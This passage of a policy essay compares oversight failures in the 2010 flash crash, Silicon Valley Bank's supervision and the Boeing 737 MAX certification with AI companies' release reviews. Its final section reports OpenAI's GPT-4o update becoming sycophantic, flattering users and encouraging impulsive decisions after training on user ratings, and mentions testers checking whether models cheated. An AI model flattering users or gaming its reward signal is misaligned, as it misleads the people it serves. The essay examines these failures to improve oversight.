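The FCA has said it will rely on its existing regulations for AI rather than add new ones, so these trials are an important way to learn whether those rules are adequate. Many of the participants are large banks, which can afford more testing and monitoring than a start-up can. A trial also covers only the AI model in use at the time, and a firm may later replace it. The FCA plans to publish an evaluation in early 2027. To show whether the trials protect customers, it would need to report errors, complaints and any products that firms changed or withdrew as a result.

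## Market crashes and bank runs faster than supervisors

A sandbox test lasts for months, so a case officer has time to notice a problem and stop it. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market plunged and recovered in about half an hour. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw most of its deposits in two days. Both events happened too fast for supervisors to study them and choose a response, so the outcome depended on earlier preparation. In 2010 no rule paused trading in a plunging share on every exchange at once. In 2023 supervisors had known about many of the bank's weaknesses for more than a year but had not made it fix them.

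### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reproduces the official account by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

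At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shares against a fall. Its computer program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 100,000, its target for the next minute would rise from 1,800 to 9,000.

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300 and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They also traded heavily with one another. This raised the volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

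By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. The futures exchange's computers then stopped trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The market's fall briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion in value, according to NBC5. Exchanges had had a rule for halting the whole market since the 1987 crash, but it applied only if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent, and the Dow fell slightly less than that.

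### The dispute over the cause

The SEC and the CFTC (2010) published a preliminary report 12 days after the flash crash, but their full findings took nearly five months. The SEC had no single record of share trading, so its staff had to assemble one from the records of many exchanges and brokers.

The fund manager, Waddell & Reed, objected that its sales were only about 1 per cent of the day's volume and that the market would normally have absorbed them (FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*). The CFTC's chairman said they were about 9 per cent of volume during the sell-off. Both figures are roughly right, but the second is more relevant because buyers were scarce in those minutes.

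Kirilenko and colleagues used records of each account's trades to examine the role of high-frequency traders. The 16 most active accounts made up 29 per cent of E-mini trading volume that day, compared with 34 per cent on the previous three days. Their combined holdings rarely exceeded 4,000 contracts and followed much the same pattern as on an ordinary day. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not start the crash but made it worse by buying or selling the last contracts available at a price just before the price moved.

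The official account drew on the study's early results, so the study does not independently confirm it. Some of the researchers had worked for the CFTC, and outsiders can't check the analysis because the data are confidential.

In 2015 US authorities charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London. He had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which made it look as if more people wanted to sell. He pleaded guilty in 2016. The official report had not mentioned him, although the CFTC had account-level records of E-mini trading. His part in the crash is uncertain, because he switched off his program about five minutes before the lowest point.

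### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010, before there was agreement on the cause, the SEC approved an automatic pause in trading for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in it for five minutes. The SEC later extended the rule to other shares. But the pause came only after a trade at an extreme price, so a single typing error could trigger it.

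In April 2013 exchanges began replacing these pauses with price bands, which prevent the extreme trade from happening. For a large company's shares, a band works like this:

1. Computers calculate the average price over the previous five minutes.
2. They set limits 5 per cent above and below it.
3. Exchanges refuse any trade outside those limits.
4. If the price gets stuck at a limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and then restarts with an auction.

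Suppose a share has averaged $40. The band runs from $38 to $42, so someone who mistakenly offers shares at $20 can't sell them for less than $38. If many people really want to sell, the lowest offer may reach $38 and stay there. Trading then pauses, which gives buyers time to find out whether there is bad news. If the average instead falls to $39 over several minutes, the band moves to $37.05 to $40.95, so the share can still fall a long way, but more slowly.

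The bands worked badly on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Most involved exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and themselves trade like shares. Traders could not easily value a fund while some of the shares it held were paused or had not yet opened, so many avoided trading it. Some funds fell by more than 20 per cent, although their holdings fell much less. A fund could also reopen at too low a price, and the new band around that price then held back its recovery. Exchanges later agreed common rules for reopening, which extend a pause if buyers and sellers are still far apart.

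Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has triggered a 15-minute market-wide halt in share trading. A 13 per cent fall triggers another, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. These limits were first tested in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The index reached the 7 per cent limit on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March but never the 13 per cent limit.

Trading resumed in an orderly way after each halt, although the index still ended 16 March down 12 per cent. Halts are meant to give people time to think, and they cannot prevent a fall that reflects real bad news. They might speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before the limit is reached. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant sign of this in March 2020, but the exchanges were judging their own system. Four halts in one crisis are also too few to show how the market would have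 behaved without them.

### The audit trail

Within weeks of the flash crash, the SEC proposed a single record of share and options trading so that investigators could reconstruct the next crash quickly. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges, which had to build the system together, missed their first deadline in 2017 and replaced their main contractor in 2019. Brokers began reporting trades in June 2020, ten years after the crash, and the part that identifies customers was not fully working until 2024.

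The first trading pauses took about five weeks to introduce, because they needed only a measurable limit and the exchanges' agreement to stop trading a share that reached it. The audit trail took longer. It had to follow each order from customer to broker to exchange, and its builders disagreed about who should pay and how to protect the data. Regulators could therefore limit the damage from sudden crashes long before they could explain one quickly.

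### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. As money poured into that industry, the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. It put much of the money into long-term government and mortgage bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. A bank can hold such bonds until they pay out in full, but it may have to sell them at a loss if customers want their money sooner. About 94 per cent of the deposits had no federal insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did.

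On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw $42 billion the next day, a quarter of all deposits, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). On 10 March they requested another $100 billion, which the bank could not pay, and California's regulator closed the bank. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days before it failed in 2008.

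The Federal Reserve and the state of California supervised the bank together. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review reports that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings (formal instructions to fix a problem) when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks.

Six of the supervisors' findings concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who want their money back. About half concerned computer systems, data or outside suppliers, and only one concerned interest-rate risk. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed that risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. The bank had breached its own limits for long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017 without coming to harm, which may have led to a normalisation of deviance like NASA's.

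A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervisors had become distracted from the core financial risks and behaved more like management consultants. The list partly supports this view, because supervisors knew about many separate weaknesses but did not fully appreciate how dangerous the uninsured deposits and long-term bonds were together.

### Slow action in a stricter category

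The Federal Reserve supervises banks more strictly once they have more than $100 billion in assets. Until 2018 the threshold was $50 billion, and raising it delayed closer supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Examiners' hours on the bank fell by more than 40 per cent between 2017 and 2020. They used a computer model developed for much smaller banks to help plan their work, and in both 2019 and 2020 it recommended only 50 hours on liquidity.

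The bank moved to the stricter category in 2021. Supervisors had not prepared for the change, partly because they did not want to seem to be applying large-bank rules early. The Federal Reserve's San Francisco branch asked for 12 more people in March 2021, but the new team was not complete until August 2022. The rules also gave the bank time to adjust, so its first official stress test was not due until 2024.

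| Date | What supervisors did or learned |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank satisfactory overall and its liquidity strong |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, but put off new ratings for six months |
| May 2022 | Issued urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| June 2022 | Surveillance staff warned about large losses on its bonds |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 |
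| November 2022 | Found its interest-rate model unreliable and planned another downgrade |
| February 2023 | Staff told the Federal Reserve's governors that the bank's unrealised losses had reached 110 per cent of its capital |

In late 2021 the new team considered a downgrade. Their colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier, so officials decided they needed more evidence. In interviews for the Federal Reserve's review, staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this, but the pressure made them slower to act.

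The need for consensus added to the delay. The San Francisco branch formally had the power to set the bank's ratings, but in practice it sought consensus with the Federal Reserve's Board in Washington. Board staff also graded the branch's performance, which gave the branch a reason to defer to them. After the August downgrade, officials from both offices and the state regulator began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing its problems. They delayed it while they considered whether upcoming examinations would add anything. It was still a draft when the bank failed the following March.

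Supervisors gave too little weight to the risk of leaving the bank as it was while they waited for the next examination. Waiting seemed reasonable each time because another examination would provide more evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* calls this approach "too deliberative". According to Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), the review could find no single cause for the delays, and compared with the review, the inspector general's report put more blame on the staff and less on the 2018 law that raised the threshold.

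Earlier action might not have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve concluded that stricter capital and liquidity rules would have made it more resilient but might not have prevented its failure. The record also looks clearer in hindsight. Other banks had unresolved supervisory findings and survived, and if interest rates had stayed low, a harsh downgrade in 2021 might have looked like an overreaction. Still, the 16 months between the liquidity findings and the run gave supervisors enough time to press the bank to raise capital or hold more cash.

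### Why a trading halt would not have solved the bank's problem

Exchanges lacked a suitable trading halt during the flash crash, and the one they later adopted takes effect automatically. A similar halt on bank withdrawals would do much more harm. Investors can usually wait five minutes to sell a share, but a company that can't reach its deposits may be unable to pay its staff. Customers who feared such a halt might also start a run earlier.

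An automatic rule would have been more useful months before the run. From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its own test of whether it had enough cash for a crisis. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that these failures broke a regulation and should have led to an order for immediate action. Supervisors instead accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational". A limit that triggered a mandatory response would have left less room for this interpretation, although the bank could still have changed the assumptions behind its test, as it did in 2022.

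### What supervisors had changed by 2026

After the failure, the Federal Reserve agreed to review how it supervised fast-growing banks and how it moved them between categories. Its later changes responded more to the complaint that examiners had focused on the wrong things. Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. Examiners can now base a safety finding only on a problem that has significantly harmed a bank's finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if the bank didn't fix it.

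One proposed test for significant harm is whether losses would leave a bank short of capital when its bonds are valued at market prices. Silicon Valley Bank would have failed that test by the autumn of 2022, so the new approach might have drawn examiners' attention to its main weakness sooner. But examiners also need evidence that their estimate of the risk is plausible, and a demand for more evidence was one reason they acted slowly before. The May 2022 warnings about the bank's board and risk management might have been harder to issue under the new standard, because the harm depended on what happened to interest rates and depositors.

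Examiners also now rely more on a bank's own auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless those auditors are ineffective. Examiners compare groups of banks less often. Such comparisons can reveal an outlier, but waiting for a comparison planned for 2023 contributed to the delay at Silicon Valley Bank.

The number of open findings at large banks fell in the second half of 2025. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve began reviewing all the remaining safety findings, and it closed or downgraded some that did not meet the new standard, according to its *Supervisory Developments*. More large banks have also counted as "well managed" since the Federal Reserve changed the definition in January 2026. These figures therefore can't show whether banks have become safer.

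The Federal Reserve has also hired a consulting firm, Starling Trust Sciences, to review the 2023 bank failures again. The Fed says its first review was rushed and limited in scope (Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*). Senators questioned the firm's independence in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) because of its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who led the loosening of bank rules in 2019. By July the firm had reportedly asked for more time and new terms.

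## Aircraft certification delegated to the manufacturer

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, delegates much more of its work than bank examiners do when they rely on a bank's own auditors. Employees of Boeing and other manufacturers decide on the agency's behalf whether many parts of their own companies' designs meet the safety rules. This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

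### Why the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees

Certifying an airliner can take five years and produces many long documents. US law lets the FAA delegate parts of this work, and most other aviation authorities also delegate, according to *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical specialists to each Boeing programme.

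In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. At that rate, replacing the 1,500 Boeing employees who do delegated work would cost about $270 million. The FAA may find it harder to get the expertise than the money, because many of the people who understand a new Boeing system well enough to review it already work for Boeing.

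### How the delegation works

1. **Rules.** The FAA and the company agree which rules apply. A new version of an existing aircraft can keep some older rules for parts that have not changed. The MAX was a version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967.
2. **Plans.** The company writes plans for showing that each system complies. The FAA delegated acceptance of about 40 per cent of the MAX's plans at first, and more later.
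3. **Findings.** Company employees, acting as the FAA's delegates, check the tests and analyses and sign that the design complies.
4. **Oversight.** The FAA reviews the items it has kept and audits the delegates.
5. **Certificates.** The FAA issues a type certificate for the design. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the FAA can let the company issue.

The delegates are supposed to work without pressure from colleagues, but the manufacturer pays them, just as AI companies pay the staff who test their models.

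### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX handled differently from earlier 737s because its engines were larger and mounted in a different position. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) explains that Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail. The system relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air.

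Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed turns. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft's handling near a stall was unacceptable, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Gates (2019) reported in the Seattle Times that the original safety analysis gave a limit of 0.6 degrees for each movement, but the final version of MCAS could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees at a time.

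*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the main source of evidence about what Boeing knew. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote it from company records and interviews.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic" |
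| June 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, to avoid extra certification and training. A delegate agreed |
| December 2015 | A delegate asked whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS |
| March 2016 | Two senior managers approved the stronger low-speed version. Hours later, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual |
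| June 2016 | After a test flight, a delegate raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings. Colleagues dismissed them |
| March 2017 | The FAA certified the aircraft |

### What the FAA knew

The officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual did not know about the stronger version. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). Boeing had submitted no certification documents describing the change (AIN, *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA*, 2020).

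The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself, but late in the process it delegated final approval to Boeing (Insurance Journal (2020)). By then it had little reason to suspect a problem. Boeing had revised documents written for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. NASA engineers had seen damage for years and come to treat it as normal, whereas most of the FAA's certification staff never saw the warning signs.

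### An outdated safety assessment

Boeing did not update its preliminary safety assessment to cover the low-speed version of MCAS, and after the redesign it did not analyse what would happen if parts of the system failed. It also assumed that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily correct. A pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could then activate again.

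The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect. The panel found no studies to support it and cited research in which airline pilots took much longer.

Boeing's calculation of how often MCAS might fail was also questionable. Boeing had classed a false activation as "hazardous", so its probability had to be no more than about 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of a system failure by the chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range, which it put at 1 in 1,000. The system itself could therefore fail as often as 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the limit. The panel objected that the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. The figure also did not fit the crashes, in which a faulty sensor triggered MCAS soon after take-off.

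### Schedule and cost pressure

Boeing was competing with Airbus's A320neo and wanted to keep costs down. In 2012 it cut 2,000 hours of electronics testing and considered cutting 8,000 hours of simulator work. Managers kept a clock in a conference room that counted down to events such as the first flight, though many sound projects also have deadlines.

A contract with Southwest Airlines gave Boeing a more direct reason to play down MCAS. If the FAA required simulator training for pilots switching from the previous 737, Boeing would have to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose $200 million to nearly $400 million. Describing MCAS as a significant new function would have made a simulator requirement more likely.

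In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the delegates who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Gates reported that FAA managers had also pushed their own engineers to delegate safety assessments and approve the results quickly.

### The decision to keep flying after the first crash

On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

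On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. The order did not mention MCAS. On 3 December the agency completed a risk assessment, which a U.S. House committee discussed at a hearing a year later. The agency estimated that without a fix, about 15 more fatal crashes would occur over the life of a fleet expected to reach 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

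The estimate was a less obvious reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it implied a small risk in the short term. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would be about one for every 9,600 years of service. Only about 300 were flying that winter. In four and a half months they would complete about 110 years of service between them, so the chance of another crash would be roughly 1 per cent. Officials also expected their order to pilots to reduce the risk.

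But the MAX's record gave reason to doubt the FAA's estimate. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the MAX had been in service for 17 months and Boeing had delivered no more than about 250 of them, so the fleet had completed at most 350 aircraft-years of service. One crash in that time was more than 25 times the rate the FAA expected, though a single crash is too few to establish a rate. The estimate also depended on how often pilots would recover, which Boeing and the FAA had already misjudged.

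On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. The plane stayed grounded for 20 months while Boeing corrected faults listed in FAA (2022), including MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands.

### The case for delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the FAA's process with helping to produce an excellent safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than a decade. The panel concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays properly involved.

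A committee appointed by the US transport secretary also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the proper process and that the certification system was effective overall, but recommended reforms (AVweb's *Committee Finds Proper Process Followed In MAX Certification*). Leading House Republicans agreed that the FAA had followed its process, but said the agency needed to re-examine the assumptions behind that process (Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020)).

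The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation. It is weaker evidence that delegation works for new software, because most of the flights in that record used designs whose faults had already had years to appear. Having followed the process is also a weak defence if the process let a dangerous design through.

Abolishing delegation might not have prevented the crashes. FAA engineers would still have depended on Boeing's documents, which did not describe the stronger MCAS. But some delegates had information that the FAA lacked. At least four knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2017 another delegate learned that the alert for when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree did not work on most MAX aircraft, and agreed to delay the repair until 2020. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines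 about the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

### What the regulator has to keep

The regulator needs to decide for itself which features are new or dangerous enough to examine. The FAA instead relied on manufacturers to say which changes were significant, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Some other authorities publish criteria for this decision, such as how critical or novel a feature is. The regulator also needs to revisit the decision when the design changes. MCAS, for example, looked fairly harmless when Boeing first described it.

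To decide well which items to delegate, the FAA needs enough experienced engineers to review difficult ones itself when it chooses to. This takes far fewer people than replacing every delegate. Delegates also need to be free to contact these engineers, but Boeing's procedures required delegates to try to settle problems internally first and to file a summary if they spoke to the FAA.

Assumptions about how people behave need independent testing too. Even during the MAX's recertification, Boeing improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times, according to a Senate Commerce Committee report that drew on whistleblowers' accounts.

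### Investigators, incident reports and foreign regulators

Accident investigators are separate from the officials who approved the aircraft, so they have less reason to defend the approval. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. In September 2019 it criticised the assumption that pilots would respond correctly while several alarms were sounding. Indonesia's investigators published their final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019, seven months after the second crash. Investigation can prevent a fault from being repeated for decades, but may be too slow to stop the next accident.

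Confidential reporting can reveal problems before anyone dies. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports from US pilots and others, and removed their names before sharing the reports. Pilots have less to fear from admitting a mistake to NASA because it cannot punish them. In November 2018 one captain used the system to complain that the MAX's manual was inadequate. A similar system might have helped after the Lion Air flight to Jakarta, if the crew had described what they did and somebody had read the report within hours. It would have been less useful for finding the cause before the first crash, because pilots who had never heard of MCAS could not have identified it. Boeing's delegates could have identified it, so they also needed a safe way to report.

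Foreign regulators usually accept much of the FAA's work, which saves them from duplicating it but can lead them to repeat its mistakes. After the second 737 MAX crash, they stopped waiting for the FAA. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the international panel's findings a blow to the agency's long-established primacy. The European regulator did its own review and cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Repeating every review would be wasteful, but a second review of a few critical systems might have exposed the reliance on one sensor.

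### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority since then

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, including software that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on critical design features. The law also gives the agency more say over who becomes a delegate and bans interference with delegates' work.

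Some reforms have been slow. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, two of which were still open in June 2026. One of the two was to update the rule on new versions of old aircraft so that it dealt properly with new technology, an issue central to the MAX's problems.

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel came off a MAX in flight, and the FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing the final checks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for both aircraft because its findings and Boeing's were similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the production limit had risen to 47 a month.

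The FAA and Boeing took turns deciding whether finished aircraft were fit to fly. This was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare Boeing's judgement with its own before giving up control. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching and may be less careful later. The test also covered only finished aircraft, so it could not show whether a delegate would now speak up about a dangerous design.

On 20 October 2026 the FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10. Congress had earlier exempted it from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, on condition that MAX aircraft received other safety improvements, including a better check on angle-of-attack readings. The approval started the deadlines for making these improvements to US-registered aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026).

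## Release decisions at AI companies

Leading AI developers usually decide for themselves when to release a model, although the European Union's AI Act and some other laws impose duties on them. Boeing needed a certificate from the FAA before airlines could fly the 737 MAX, even though its own employees checked much of the plane. AI developers also have less time than Boeing did to review each product, because they may release several models a year.

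### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers abilities that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone create a biological weapon. If a model reaches the "High" threshold for one of these abilities, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

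In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company lists the checks it used at the time:

1. **Capability tests.** Staff run the model on standard sets of questions in areas such as mathematics and coding. They also test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
2. **Hands-on testing.** Experienced staff spend time talking to the model to see whether anything seems wrong. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks".
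3. **Safeguards tests.** Staff check how the model responds to malicious users and to questions about subjects such as suicide. For the most advanced models, people inside and outside the company also try to make the model misbehave, which is known as red teaming.
4. **A trial on users.** A small number of users get the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one. This is called an A/B test.

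When a model may have dangerous abilities, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs. Top executives can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with the company's legal obligations, some of which depend on how much computing power went into a model.

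This process depends heavily on the capability tests. If they suggest that a model could not help with a serious attack, OpenAI can release it with lighter safeguards, so a test that underestimates the model can lead to a false approval.

Outsiders have little means of checking whether OpenAI does what it says in these documents, and even insiders may struggle. An anonymous former employee told the newsletter Obsolete in April 2025 that information about safety procedures was "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. This is one person's experience, but a published framework offers little protection if the staff who should follow it don't know what it requires.

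### Shorter testing windows

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper's eight sources, all familiar with the matter, also described fewer resources and less thorough tests. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had spent six months on GPT-4 but sometimes got less than a week for newer models. One current tester called this reckless, because more powerful models should make the company more cautious. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also covered the story, but all three articles summarise the Financial Times investigation, so they do not confirm it independently.

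OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI had just updated. This did not answer the complaint, since a company can set sensible thresholds and still give testers too little time to find out whether a model has crossed them. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the updated framework also no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

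Automation can save a lot of time, but experience at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, suggests that it has limits. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff running one of its main evaluations first experiment with the model on a small set of tasks to find the software tools that bring out its full ability. The model then attempts each task in a larger set six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all. These take about a day in theory, but equipment breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check whether the model succeeded honestly or cheated, so the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

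Rushed tests are more likely to underestimate a model's abilities, because testers can easily skip the preparation needed to bring them out fully. The patent studies found a similar bias towards approval, but nobody has published a comparable study of AI models, so the evidence that shorter testing periods lead companies to release dangerous models is indirect.

### The GPT-4o update

Two weeks after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, which meant that it flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company withdrew the update within days and then published an unusually detailed account of how the update had passed review.

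During training, OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of the answers that score well. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of earlier answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

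For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 2 points above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If feedback counts for 20 per cent of the total, the candid answer scores 1 point higher overall (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If feedback counts for half, the flattering answer scores half a point higher, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

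The checks before release gave mixed results:

| Check | What OpenAI had found before release |
|---|---|
| Standard tests, including those of behaviour | Generally looked good |
| A/B test | The users who tried the update seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching related problems |

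The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem in training. A model that had learned to please users was likely to do well, so two favourable results looked like stronger evidence than they were. The expert testers were the only reviewers likely to notice the change, but they had no test or agreed name for what bothered them. In terms of Weick's work on sensemaking, they had noticed a cue but not yet worked out what it meant.

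The update had good test results, but a few specialists were uneasy about it. OpenAI's managers released it because users had liked it, a decision the company later called "the wrong call". As on the night before the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to stop had to prove there was a problem.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff watched how people used the model over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong with its behaviour. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst of it. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

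This was a quick recovery by the standards of a drug regulator, partly because sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, where millions of people could notice it within days. Two days of monitoring would probably have missed a rare fault, or one that harmed people slowly. OpenAI could also restore the old model because it ran the service on its own computers, whereas a developer cannot replace copies of a model that others have downloaded. Restoring the old model could not undo any decisions that people had already made on the new one's advice.

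OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try updates early. It also said that problems such as deception and unreliability could now block a release, even if staff could not measure them precisely. Before this, it had used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

Almost everything known about the review comes from OpenAI. Its account of what went wrong is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company, but it is weaker evidence that the remedies worked. OpenAI also does not say how long the testers had or blame a lack of time, so the update does not confirm the Financial Times story. Running the same tests for more days might have produced the same good results.

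### When a test can no longer rule out danger

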